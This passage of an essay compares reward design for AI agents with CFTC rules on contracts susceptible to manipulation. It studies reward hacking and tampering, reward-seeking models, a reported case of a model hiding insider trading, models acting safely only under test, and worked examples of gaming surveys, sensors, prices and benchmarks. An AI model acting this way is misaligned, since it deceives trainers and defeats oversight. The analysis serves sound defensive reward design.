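A language model also starts with much more knowledge than the agent in the 21-step market, which had to learn the effect of every trade from experience. The model's training text probably includes accounts of the Hunts' silver purchases and the LIBOR scandal. If it manipulates a price on its first attempt, it may be copying something it has read, which would make the experiment poor evidence about whether agents can discover manipulation themselves. The model would still be no safer to use, because a designer can't rely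 on the manipulation being hard to find by chance.

A model can also learn from the same text that manipulation is illegal and that people get caught. Knowing this may make the model less likely to try manipulation, or more likely to hide it. It may also help the model recognise an artificial test and behave better there than it would with a real account. A simulated trader whose only inputs are the price and its holdings can't tell the two apart.

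In a 2024 experiment mentioned by Dharna and colleagues, Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to act as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model engaged in insider trading by using confidential information, then tried to cover it up. An insider profits from knowing where a price will go and does not need to move it, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have manipulated a price.

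Dharna and colleagues mostly excluded such experiments from their collection because they were designed to see whether a model would misbehave. They preferred cases that surprised people who were working on something else. A staged test can still show that a model is capable of something, and it is often the only safe way to find out, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

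### Shortcuts that raise a score

Researchers have more evidence about what language models do when they can exploit a grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four controlled environments that each offered the model a shortcut. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that an automatic metric would reward, and change a score that the environment left exposed.

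Changing the score is reward tampering, while copying text is closer to gaming. Neither requires a market or any power over the outside world. Both are more like a bank's false LIBOR report than Amaranth's costly gas sales.

In some cases, the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a trainer who watched only performance would have seen no reason to worry. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove once the model had learned them. Fixing a faulty reward may therefore not be enough, because a model trained on the faulty version may still use the shortcut.

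### Habits and reward-seeking

An agent that takes a shortcut may be following a habit that training happened to strengthen, or it may be trying to get reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a system that chooses actions because they lead to more reward in the current training episode.

The difference between an agent acting out of habit and one seeking reward matters when a designer fixes a loophole. Suppose a shop's agent has learned to buy its own goods, and the owner stops counting those purchases. An agent acting out of habit will keep buying until further training weakens the habit. A reward-seeker that understands the change will stop at once and look for another method, such as giving a customer money to buy the goods. Because it stopped so quickly, the owner might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

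Reward-seekers are hard to identify from normal behaviour. A good grader usually rewards what users want, so an agent that cares about its score may give the same answers as one that cares about users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed.

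Later versions sided with the grader more often. All the versions came from the same training run, so this is good evidence that training strengthened the tendency. The approach is related to the CoinRun test of intent. Højmark and colleagues also use CoinRun to explain how a system can behave correctly for the wrong reasons.

The result comes from a single run of one model. Companies normally give models safety training before release, which could weaken the tendency or just make it harder to see. The researchers also had to teach the models about the conflict, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to infer what its grader rewarded.

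The result also does not show that these models would manipulate a market. The models understood the grader as having preferences they could try to satisfy, but nobody's preferences determine the average price of second-hand board games. A model that aims to please the publisher might decline to buy up the games because doing so would defeat the purpose of the reward, while a model that aims only for a high number would buy them. Both kinds of model might have sided with the grader in the experiment.

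### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Companies train language models on many kinds of task, and each may have its own flawed reward. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One might hope for the opposite, because no single trick works in all of the tasks.

Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes and can succeed either with a trick that works in only one environment or with a general strategy, which is to work out what the reward depends on and do that. The trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy, meaning the model is 1,000 times as likely to use it. Each episode multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that episode's environment by 1.01.

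If all 1,000 episodes take place in one environment, the weights of both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. If the episodes are split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick works in only 100 episodes and its weight grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The general strategy works in all 1,000, so its weight grows by a factor of about 21,000, which makes it nearly eight times as likely as the local trick in any one environment.

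*Physics of RL* works out the idea in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very unlikely, provided that training is varied enough. If the initial probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking takes over from those where it doesn't. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability therefore multiplies the variety needed for reward-seeking to take over by a roughly constant factor.

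These predictions come from simplified models, and real training differs from them in important ways. In the invented example, every episode strengthens both strategies, but if a real model almost never thinks about reward, training will rarely reinforce that thinking. Thinking about reward also takes effort and may lead to mistakes that a simple habit would avoid. Either difference could keep reward-seeking rare for a long time.

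Reward-seeking competes with honest effort, which means trying to do what the user wants. Honest effort also works in many environments, and training should strengthen it wherever the reward is accurate. In the invented example, if honest effort also succeeded in all 1,000 episodes, it would grow by the same factor of about 21,000 as reward-seeking. If it failed to earn the reward in 100 of those episodes because one environment's reward was faulty, it would grow by a factor of only about 7,800, and reward-seeking would gain on it by a factor of 2.7. That advantage comes entirely from the faulty reward, so correcting it would remove the advantage, however varied the rest of the training was.

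## The rule that a contract must not be readily susceptible to manipulation

A model can keep using a shortcut after its trainer has repaired the reward, so it is better to find a faulty reward before training starts. Futures exchanges have to make a similar check on every contract they list, because Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act allows only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. This principle is one of 23 that an exchange must follow to keep its federal designation.

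The principle gives no method for deciding which contracts meet it. The main guidance is Appendix C to Part 38 of the CFTC's rules, published in the CFTC's *Core Principles and Other Requirements for Designated Contract Markets* (2012). An exchange may use methods that the appendix does not mention, and the CFTC judges each contract separately.

### What an exchange has to show

Under Appendix C, an exchange should consult the people who would use the contract and describe the market for the underlying goods, normally with at least three years of data. It should document its sources well enough for CFTC staff to repeat its estimates.

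If the contract ends in physical delivery, the exchange has to estimate the deliverable supply, including for the months when supply is lowest. CME Group objected to a draft that excluded all goods committed to a commercial use from the estimate. The CFTC narrowed the exclusion to goods committed under long-term agreements. An exchange can count even those if sellers can regularly buy them at ordinary prices.

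An exchange should assess the market behind a cash-settled contract in a similar way. Suppose it wants to list a hazelnut contract that pays according to the average price dealers report on the last Friday of each month. It should start with the size and liquidity of the hazelnut market. The CFTC treats very few transactions, or very few people supplying prices, as a warning sign. A 20-ton purchase is half the market if dealers trade only 40 tons on a typical Friday, but it hardly matters if they trade 5,000.

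The price data should also be reliable, public, timely and acceptable to the businesses that would use the contract. The exchange could interview hazelnut merchants, for example, and document that they already use the price in their own deals. Merchants who use the price have a reason to notice errors in it. But wide acceptance alone is weak evidence that a price is reliable, since the financial industry accepted LIBOR while traders were distorting it.

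The calculation should remove unrepresentative data or reduce its effect. Appendix C does not prescribe a formula, so a median and a trimmed mean could both qualify. An exchange that surveys dealers itself should choose reputable ones who represent the market and contact them while trading is active, because dealers contacted before any trading that day could offer only opinions.

The draft also required such a survey to have at least four sources if none of them traded for themselves, and at least eight if they did. CME Group replied that some industries do not have eight independent firms, and suggested using transactions that cover at least 51% of production instead. Argus, a price reporting agency, said that in less liquid markets only a few firms may volunteer data. The CFTC dropped the minimum. This helps an industry with five producers, but the markets with the fewest sources are also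 among the easiest to manipulate. CME Group's alternative would not have solved this, because one firm with 60% of production could satisfy it alone.

If an outside company calculates the price, the exchange should verify that the company's business practices limit the opportunity and incentive to manipulate it. For example, the company might forbid its employees from trading derivatives, or publish the names of its sources and the prices they quote. Publishing them lets outsiders check the figures, but it also lets traders confirm that a source they bribed quoted the promised price. Where practical, the exchange should also arrange to share information with the company.

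Trading in the contract should end before anyone publishes the index or determines the settlement value, unless the exchange shows that futures trading would not distort the calculation. If hazelnut futures stop trading on Thursday, nobody can add to a position on Friday afternoon after seeing how far the price has moved. But a trader who already holds futures can still buy hazelnuts on Friday. This rule would probably not have stopped Amaranth, which already held its swaps when it began selling gas futures.

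The exchange should also consider whether holidays would leave too few transactions to determine the settlement value. That precaution works for a contract that settles on a known date, but Neil Phillips's option paid out if the exchange rate touched a certain level at any time, so he could choose the night after Christmas to push it there. Similarly, a trainer who gives a bonus when an agent's rating first reaches 4.5 lets the agent choose the quietest moment to push it there.

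### Contracts that do not depend on a price

Appendix C has only three short paragraphs on contracts that settle on something other than a price. An exchange that relies on an outside source should consider where the data come from, how the source calculates the result, what keeps the result accurate and whether the source protects it against unauthorised or early release. On other matters, the exchange should follow the guidance on the terms of cash-settled contracts.

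These paragraphs do not mention whether one person can decide the event. A contract on whether George Santos would attend the State of the Union address could do well on all these points, because television cameras reliably record who attends. The CFTC took up this problem in 2026, in its staff advisories and its discussion of determinative capacity. In March it was still asking the public which factors make an event contract readily susceptible to manipulation, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

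### Position limits

An exchange can also make manipulation less profitable by limiting how many contracts one speculator may hold. For contracts settled by physical delivery, the limit traditionally applies in the spot month, when the contract expires and delivery takes place. The guideline that preceded Appendix C (still online as *Appendix A to Part 40* of the Code of Federal Regulations) capped this limit at a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Appendix C leaves the details to separate rules on position limits.

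Such a limit would have helped in the earlier wheat corner, where the warehouses held 12 million bushels and one buyer held contracts for 10 million. A limit of a quarter of the supply would cap the buyer's contracts at 3 million bushels. If the buyer held that many and everyone else had closed theirs, some sellers would be forced to get wheat from the buyer only if the buyer owned more than 9 million bushels. Even a buyer who owned all 12 million could collect the extra 60 cents on only 3 million, or $1.8 million. The buyer would still lose $2.4 million selling the wheat afterwards, so the corner would no longer be worthwhile.

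The old guideline set no fraction for cash-settled contracts and required only that the spot-month limit be low enough to minimise the potential for manipulation. In the earlier model of a settlement window, a trader with a fixed cost of $1,000 needed a stake above 632 to profit, so a limit of 632 would have been low enough. An exchange would rarely know a trader's costs that precisely. A trader could also hold a private contract that the limit did not cover, as Avista did.

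A trainer can limit an agent's stake by capping the reward. If a shop's owner stops counting sales above 1,100 a month, an agent that would normally sell 1,000 gains nothing by faking more than 100. It also gains nothing from real sales above the cap, so the cap is useful mainly when the owner does not expect honest work to exceed it.

Under the old guideline, exchanges also had to combine a trader's positions in different contracts on the same commodity. A trainer who runs many copies of an agent faces a similar problem. Suppose one trader with a stake of 1,000 in a price would buy 500 units, and that stake is instead split equally among 100 copies. If each copy pursues only its own reward, they will buy about 10 units in total, because each pays for its own purchases while the other 99 share the benefit. If they cooperate, they will buy 500. A cap on each copy's stake protects the price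 only as long as the copies do not work together.

### What "readily" allows

A trader with enough money could move almost any price, so a rule against every contract that someone might manipulate would leave exchanges almost nothing to list. The word "readily" makes the test a matter of degree. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026), CFTC staff asked exchanges whether some kinds of sports contract might be "more readily susceptible" than others.

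Neither Core Principle 3 nor Appendix C specifies how difficult a contract must be to manipulate. Two people can agree that manipulating a contract would cost $1 million and still disagree about whether the exchange may list it. The designer of a reward can avoid some of this vagueness by setting a threshold in advance, such as rejecting any reward that the agent could manipulate by spending less than ten times what it would gain.

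The threshold should probably be stricter for an agent in training than for a human trader, because training involves more trial and error. Suppose a trick is so obscure that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A trader who tries 20 ideas has a 0.2% chance of finding the trick, while an agent that trains for 100,000 episodes has a better than 99.99% chance of finding it at least once. The agent may not repeat the trick after one success, but it is more likely to if the reward is large enough.

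### Who certifies the contract

An exchange can certify its own contract and start trading it on the next business day, or it can ask the CFTC for approval instead. If CFTC staff doubt a certification, the agency can suspend the listing while it pursues a false-certification case or considers changing the contract's terms. It can also take enforcement action against the exchange.

Terry Duffy, the chief executive of CME Group, said the process was "abused" and had made it possible to offer markets prone to manipulation and insider trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exchange CEOs Urge Review of Easy Prediction Market Listings* (2026). CME Group competes with the newer prediction markets and used the same process to list its bitcoin futures, so Duffy is not a neutral critic. But his objection is serious, because an exchange earns fees from a popular contract whether or not anyone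 manipulates it.

CFTC staff concluded in their *Advisory with respect to Virtual Currency Derivative Product Listings* (2018) that the process had "worked well". Exchanges typically contacted staff before listing a new contract, and CME Group and Cboe discussed their bitcoin futures with staff for months. Whether the process works well depends on how many contracts staff have to discuss. There were about 1,600 new kinds of event contract in 2025, or more than six every working day.

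An older argument for light review came from a committee advising the CFTC in 1976. The regulator doesn't need proof in advance that a new contract is useful, because people will trade it if it is and usually ignore it if it isn't. This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't extend to manipulation, because a contract that is easy to manipulate may attract plenty of trading, some of it from manipulators.

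The newer exchanges asked for more certainty about self-certification in their comments on the CFTC's June 2026 proposal, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket and Other Exchanges Push CFTC for Clearer Event Contract Rules*. In response to an earlier request for comments, Cboe said that every exchange, including prediction markets, must comply fully with the core principles.

The CFTC has tried to reduce paperwork while still having exchanges analyze each contract. By June 2026 it was letting exchanges cover several contracts in one filing, as Srinivasan reports in *CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom* (2026). In July its staff warned exchanges not to file broad templates that combine many possible contracts. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) explains that staff could not tell from a template whether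 the exchange had properly evaluated each contract's data sources and settlement method. Exchanges may still certify closely related contracts together.

Contracts on whether a weather station will record 80, 81 or 82 degrees all depend on the same thermometer. But a template for contracts on whether a given person will say a given word at a given event could cover both a televised speech and a private dinner, where it would be harder to verify what was said.

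People may also read too much into a certification. A speaker on an industry panel told the trade publication FOW (2025) that many traders do not understand that one-day self-certification is neither an approval nor an objection. The futures industry association FIA wants brokers to be able to rely reasonably on an exchange's certification when they offer a contract to customers. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argued that under the June proposal a contract would be approved by default if the CFTC failed to review it, which could make it harder for a later Commission to intervene.

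The team that trains an AI agent often decides for itself whether the reward is sound and, like an exchange listing a contract, may be eager to start. In the 2018 advisory, staff suggested that an exchange report any substantial objections it had heard and explain how it had dealt with them. The team could do the same for its reward, which would give an outside reviewer a starting point.

### Six questions about a reward

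Commodities law suggests six questions for the designer of a reward. Some come from Appendix C and the rest from other parts of the law.

| Question | Legal source | In Appendix C? |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the outcome can the agent decide? | Determinative capacity, from the CFTC's 2026 proposal | No |
| How much independent activity lies behind it? | Deliverable supply; size and liquidity of the reference market | Yes |
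| Can the agent act during the measurement? | End of trading before settlement; cases about settlement windows | Partly |
| Does the gain exceed the costs charged to the agent? | Uneconomic trading; position limits | Only a general warning about incentives |
| Can the agent reach the measurement? | Safeguards for data and price providers; false-reporting cases | Yes |
| Would manipulation look different from good work? | The artificial-price element; market surveillance | No |

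Suppose an agent runs the heating in an office building where 200 people work. The owner wants the agent to keep them comfortable all week without wasting energy. Every Friday afternoon they receive a survey on their comfort that day, and the agent's reward depends on their average rating, from 1 to 5. The average is 4.2 if the agent heats the building properly all week, 3.0 if it leaves the building cold, and 4.0 if it heats the building only on Friday afternoon.

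The owner should ask how much of the outcome the agent can control using methods the owner does not want. One warm afternoon raises the rating by 1.0, while a whole warm week raises it by 1.2, so the agent can get five-sixths of the improvement while leaving people cold for most of the week.

The independent activity behind the reward is measured by the number of people who answer without influence from the agent. If only 12 people answer, the agent can raise the average by half a point by persuading three of them to change a 3 to a 5, but if 120 people answer, it has to persuade 30. More answers do not reduce the effect of the warm afternoon, because it affects everyone's rating.

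The agent can act during the measurement because it controls the heating on Friday afternoon. An exchange can end trading before settlement, but the owner cannot turn off the heating during the survey. The owner can choose the day of the survey at random and keep it secret. An agent that heats the building for one afternoon a week then has a one in five chance of heating it on the day of the survey.

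Comparing the gain with the cost is less straightforward. Suppose the owner values each rating point at $300 and subtracts the energy bill from the reward. Heating the building all week costs $200, and heating it for one afternoon costs $40. The table gives the agent's weekly reward relative to leaving the building cold.

| | No charge for energy | Energy charged, Friday survey | Energy charged, random day |
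|---|---|---|---|
| Heat all week | $360 | $160 | $160 |
| Heat one afternoon | $300 | $260 | $20 |

With the Friday survey, charging the agent for energy makes the trick more attractive than honest work. A market manipulator can usually choose to do nothing, so charging it the full cost of a manipulation can be enough to deter it. The heating agent's main alternative is to do its job, which also costs money. The owner therefore has to check that manipulation earns the agent a lower net reward than good work, even if manipulation is already worse for the agent than doing nothing.

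The agent can manipulate the measurement if it helps run the survey. Suppose it leaves the building cold, and ten people give an average rating of 3.4 while two others each give 1. If the agent drops those two from the mailing list, the average rises from 3.0 to 3.4 without any heating. Even without changing the mailing list, an agent that sees the answers as they arrive and can close the survey will close it when the average happens to be high. A separate system should therefore send the survey and store the answers, much as Appendix C calls for safeguards at price providers.

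The owner can check whether the agent did good work or only provided one warm afternoon by looking at a temperature record, which in the second case would show warm Fridays and cold Mondays. The record would look normal if the agent instead sent everyone a cheerful message about a new boiler just before the survey, but the owner could detect this by comparing ratings from days with the same temperature, with and without a message. The CFTC had no such independent check in the DRW case, and could not prove that DRW's bids had made the price artificial.

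The owner has to answer these questions separately for each method the agent might use. Keeping the survey day secret makes the warm afternoon a poor strategy but doesn't protect the mailing list. One good answer can be enough for a given method, since an agent that gains less by cheating than by working has little reason to cheat. Being able to recognise manipulation helps only if someone checks in time to correct the reward.

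### What the law does not cover

Exchanges can tolerate contracts that are somewhat susceptible to manipulation because they monitor trading, traders who lose money complain, and the CFTC can punish manipulators. A training run may have none of these protections, so a reward that is as hard to manipulate as an acceptable futures contract may still be too easy for an agent to manipulate.

The largest gap concerns an agent whose abilities grow after the designer has approved the reward. Appendix C relies heavily on past data. Three years of hazelnut trading are a reasonable guide to the fourth, because hazelnut traders do not usually become much more capable in a year. An agent may become much more capable in that time, and each reward it earns by manipulation can teach it to manipulate better.

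Suppose that when training starts, manipulating the reward takes the agent ten times as much effort as the gain is worth, and that the effort needed halves every three months as the agent becomes more skilled. After nine months, the effort is still 1.25 times the gain. After a year it is about 0.63 times the gain, so manipulation has become worthwhile even though the reward is the same. New permissions can have the same effect immediately. For example, the heating agent could not send messages about a boiler until someone gave it an email account.

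Appendix C does not require an exchange to reassess a contract when one of its traders becomes more skilled, though the law does address changes in the market. If an exchange's monitoring of a price index reveals a threat of manipulation, the CFTC requires the exchange to act, if necessary by changing the contract's terms. The exchange can also issue an emergency order, like the one that made Ferruzzi sell its soybean futures.

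A trainer can give each approval an expiry date, and ask the six questions again after a large amount of further training or whenever the agent gets a new tool or a bigger budget. In the example, reviews every three months would find that the safety margin had fallen from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. A designer who insisted on a margin of 10 would have to change the reward at the first review, about seven months before manipulation became profitable. The review depends on a good estimate of what the agent can now do, and an estimate based on its past behaviour may be too low if it has not yet had a reason to manipulate anything.

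## Testing training rewards and agent evaluations

The six questions would matter more if trainers began to reward agents on almost anything measurable, as Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that an agent trained on people's judgements can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate. They recommended "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions, and listed dozens of possible signals, including profit, sales, likes, exam results and energy consumption.

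They proposed that a neural network select and combine signals to suit the user's goal, instead of having every agent maximise a single number. The user's feedback would gradually correct the network's choices. For example, the reward for an agent that helps someone get fit might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

*The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that such corrections won't help if every available signal leads a capable agent to behave badly. For example, an agent rewarded on its user's fitness might try to force the user into endless cardio training. The reply describes the set of possible rewards as a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that it doesn't matter how cleverly the network chooses among them. Programmers can now fix a bad reward when they notice bad behaviour, but the reply predicts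 that this will stop working once an agent can anticipate the fix and hide its plans.

Combining signals does not automatically prevent manipulation. Suppose a user scores 50 for heart rate, 60 for sleep and 40 for steps, and the reward is the average, 50. An agent that persuades the user to clip the step counter to a dog can raise the steps score to 100 and the reward to 70. If the reward is instead the lowest of the three scores, the same trick raises it only from 40 to 50, and to gain more by cheating the agent must fake the heart rate too. But under this rule, a real improvement in sleep adds nothing to the reward until both other scores exceed 60.

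The reply's argument is about agents that can get around almost any obstacle. For less capable agents with less access, some signals are much safer than others.

### Five signals

| Question | Profit in a deep market | Profit in a thin market, at the last price | Accuracy of forecasts | User ratings or retention | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much can the agent decide by unwanted methods? | Very little by trading | Almost everything | Nothing for past events, sometimes a lot for live ones | Often a lot | Often everything |
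| How much independent activity lies behind it? | Thousands of traders | Perhaps one trade | Depends on the event | Many users, but the agent talks to all of them | Often one instrument |
| Can the agent act during the measurement? | Yes, with little effect | Yes | Only for live events | Yes | Usually |
| Does the gain exceed the costs charged? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if influence is free | Often | Often |
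| Can the agent reach the measurement? | No | Yes, by trading | Only if it can see or edit the answers | Yes, by influencing users | If it can reach the sensor |
| Would manipulation look different from good work? | Sometimes | Yes, once it sells | Not in the score | Rarely | Yes, with a second instrument |
| **Verdict** | Accept if the agent can only trade | Reject | Accept for past events; otherwise check the agent's reach | Use with an independent check | Use if the agent can't reach the sensor |

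An agent with $10,000 can hardly move the price of a share when other people trade billions of dollars' worth of it a day. The size of the market protects the reward only against the agent's own orders. An agent with a social media account can still spread a rumour about the company, and one that can read the company's email can trade on its secrets.

A deep market also makes learning slow. Suppose an agent's skill earns it an average of 0.05% a day, and its daily results have a standard deviation of 1%. Its average profit will be twice its standard error only after

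(2 × 1 / 0.05)² = 1,600 days

of trading, which is more than six years. The trainer can save time by using old price records, but those prices do not react to the agent's orders. The agent may then learn to place orders that would be far too large in a real market.

Profit in a thin market is much easier to raise. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 units of a digital token that last traded at $10, and it buys one more for $15. If the trainer values all 1,001 units at the last price, they are worth $15,015. Subtracting the $15 purchase leaves the agent with a recorded wealth of $15,000, up from $10,000. If the token is still worth $10, the agent has lost $5, but charging it for that loss would barely reduce its recorded gain of $5,000.

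The trainer can instead count only the cash from completed sales to independent buyers. The trick then loses money, but the agent has to wait for its reward and may sell good investments too early.

### Forecasts and the agent's reach

Everitt and colleagues point out that reward tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Training on past questions separates the environment the agent acts in from the one that determines its reward. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and later added about 100,000 generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date when the question was still open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The events were already over, so the model could not influence them.

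The model could still have seen the answers by accident, since a search service may misdate an article. Turtel and colleagues used another model to find test questions whose headlines revealed later information, and removed those questions. They also trained on each question only once, because a model that sees a question again after learning its outcome can memorise the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had a separate resolver look up the outcomes, which the forecaster never saw.

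Even with an outcome that nobody can manipulate, the training method can spoil the reward. One common method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 80%. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast does better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it does not. On average the honest forecast wins:

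0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01

But after the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how large the difference between them. The higher forecast then receives an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training moves the model towards 80%, and later towards 100%. Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. A designer therefore has to check both the outcomes and the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model.

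When questions are live, an agent could again influence the outcomes it forecasts. Every evening, the *FutureWorld* program gathers about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. The agent has to search the web before forecasting. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of this training.

The program filters out questions that are trivial, harmful or impossible to resolve objectively, but not questions whose outcomes a forecaster could influence. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. *FutureWorld* also has a daily benchmark, which included questions about the price of hogs and the words Google would say on its next earnings call. These are reasonable questions for an agent that can only search and forecast, but an agent that could write to Google's investor relations staff might influence the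 call.

Suppose the question is whether a rarely traded token will close above $1 on Friday. The reward formula can stay the same while the agent's influence changes completely:

| What the agent can do | Influence on the closing price |
|---|---|
| Forecast a Friday that has already passed | None |
| Make a secret forecast about next Friday | None |
| Search the web, then make a secret forecast | Almost none |
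| Publish its forecast | Some, if traders read it |
| Spend $5,000 on the token | Possibly enough to decide the answer |

A company that trains an agent on past questions and then gives it a trading account therefore needs to ask the six questions again before training it on live results.

Using only past questions also has a drawback. *FutureWorld* notes that a model given a fixed set of headlines never learns what to search for. A trainer can still teach much of this skill by letting the agent read websites but not buy, post, edit or send anything.

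### Ratings, retention and sensors

Silver and Sutton suggest that an assistant could learn from users' reports, such as whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. For a cake, this is better than asking an expert to judge the recipe, because the person who eats it knows how it tasted. But an honest report about a headache can leave out harm that comes later. An addictive painkiller may reduce the pain as well as a safer one, so an agent rewarded on tonight's pain has no reason to prefer the safer drug.

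A large number of users doesn't solve this problem if the same agent can influence them all. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms change users' emotional states to get more likes. They count this as reward tampering in existing systems if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to show people useful content.

Rewarding retention can even penalise good work. Suppose two language tutors have 100 learners each. The better tutor teaches 40 of them enough Spanish that they leave satisfied, and the other 60 stay. The worse tutor teaches nobody enough, but only 25 give up, so this tutor has the higher retention rate.

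Exam results, which Silver and Sutton suggest, are a better reward as long as someone independent sets and marks the exam. The tutor could still raise the average by persuading weak students not to take it, so the owner should count a missed exam as a fail. Exam results may also arrive only twice a year, whereas a user can rate every lesson.

Some sensor readings are almost impossible for an agent to influence, while others are very easy. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could earn its reward from carbon dioxide levels. A single agent can hardly affect the global level, so it would learn very little from that reward. An agent that controls a classroom's ventilation can learn quickly from the carbon dioxide level in the room, but it can also manipulate the reading by pointing a fan at the sensor.

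*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar problem. An agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can use one box to block the camera and then push both into the hole, earning 2 before step penalties. This yields more reward than pushing in one box if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. A scale under the hole would reveal the second box, as long as the agent couldn't tamper with the scale too.

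### Forecasting benchmarks

An evaluation needs the same checks as a training reward. Its score may not change the model directly, but a company may use that score to decide which model to release or trust with a bank account. Developers also train models to do well on popular evaluations.

ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasting that adds new questions every night. According to the research group Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases, for example of share prices. The score is a Brier Index adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. *The copier line*, an analysis of the published data, reproduces the market score of the superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. If B is the adjusted and rescaled Brier score, the index is

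100 × (1 − √B)

and B = 0.0596 gives 75.6.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that market questions and database questions each make up half of the overall score. Few questions have resolved so far, and most of those are database questions or cover short periods. *The copier line* counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved database questions for the superforecasters. Each market question therefore has about nine times as much weight in their average, so someone trying to distort it would get the most effect for their effort by influencing one of those 57 outcomes.

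A model that only submits forecasts has little opportunity to manipulate the outcomes it predicts. An honest, well-calibrated model also can't expect to gain by skipping hard questions, because the benchmark treats a missing forecast as 50%, and the model's own forecast never has a higher expected penalty than that. Only an overconfident model could gain by skipping questions, and it must answer at least 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard.

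An agent with web access can score well without forecasting by copying the price from the prediction market where a question came from. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.190 for the team's best model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 (lower is better). A program that only copied the price would have beaten both models, but its score would not be evidence that it could forecast an event with no market. The evaluator can publish the score of a price-copying program alongside the others, or use questions that have no market, though independent forecasts for comparison are then harder to find.

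Contests with prizes give developers a stake too. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), developers enter their own forecasting programs and compete for $175,000 a year. One question listed in *FutureEval spring results* was the average US price of petrol in April 2026. Moving a national average for a month would cost far more than the prize money. Another question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. A few officials could decide that, so the organiser should care whether an entrant knows any of them. The prizes limit the financial stake, but a company might value the publicity from winning much more.

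### Trading contests

In Turtel and colleagues' trading simulation, each model placed an imaginary one-share bet on each of 1,265 Polymarket questions. It bet on the event if its forecast was above the market price and against it if the forecast was below. Each bet cost an extra cent to allow for fees and price movements. The best-forecasting model made $52 on bets costing $433, and almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

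Imaginary bets cannot move a price, so this test is safe from market manipulation. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much the model could earn with real ones. Someone buying 10,000 shares instead of one would probably have to pay a much higher price for most of them.

A live contest with real money would answer that question but fail several others. Suppose each agent gets $10,000, and the agent whose account is worth the most at noon on the last Friday wins. The agents can trade during the measurement, and if the organiser values their holdings at the last price, the token trick works. An agent in second place also has a strong incentive to push a price just far enough to win.

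Developers could even win without moving a price. Suppose a developer enters eight agents with $10,000 each, and each agent makes three all-or-nothing bets at even odds. If the eight agents cover every combination of results, one of them must win all three bets and end with $80,000, while the other seven lose everything. The developer breaks even overall but has one agent with an impressive record.

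The organiser can prevent this by scoring the average of all a developer's accounts. It can also require agents to sell everything before the end, and average the account values at several secret times. Even if nobody cheats, luck makes a three-week contest poor evidence about which agent trades best. Over 15 trading days, the average daily return of the agent with a skill of 0.05% a day would have a standard error of about 0.26%, five times as large as its skill.

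### A simulated business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with refund requests. Its score is its year-end money balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

This score subtracts the cost of everything the agent buys, which rules out the most obvious way of buying sales. But it counts only the balance on the final day and gives no value to unsold drinks or satisfied customers. An agent that ignores refund requests in the last week keeps the money, and the year ends before those customers can stop buying from it. The evaluator could continue the simulation for an undisclosed number of weeks, which would require more computing, or give some value to stock and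 deduct unpaid refunds, which would require some debatable accounting.

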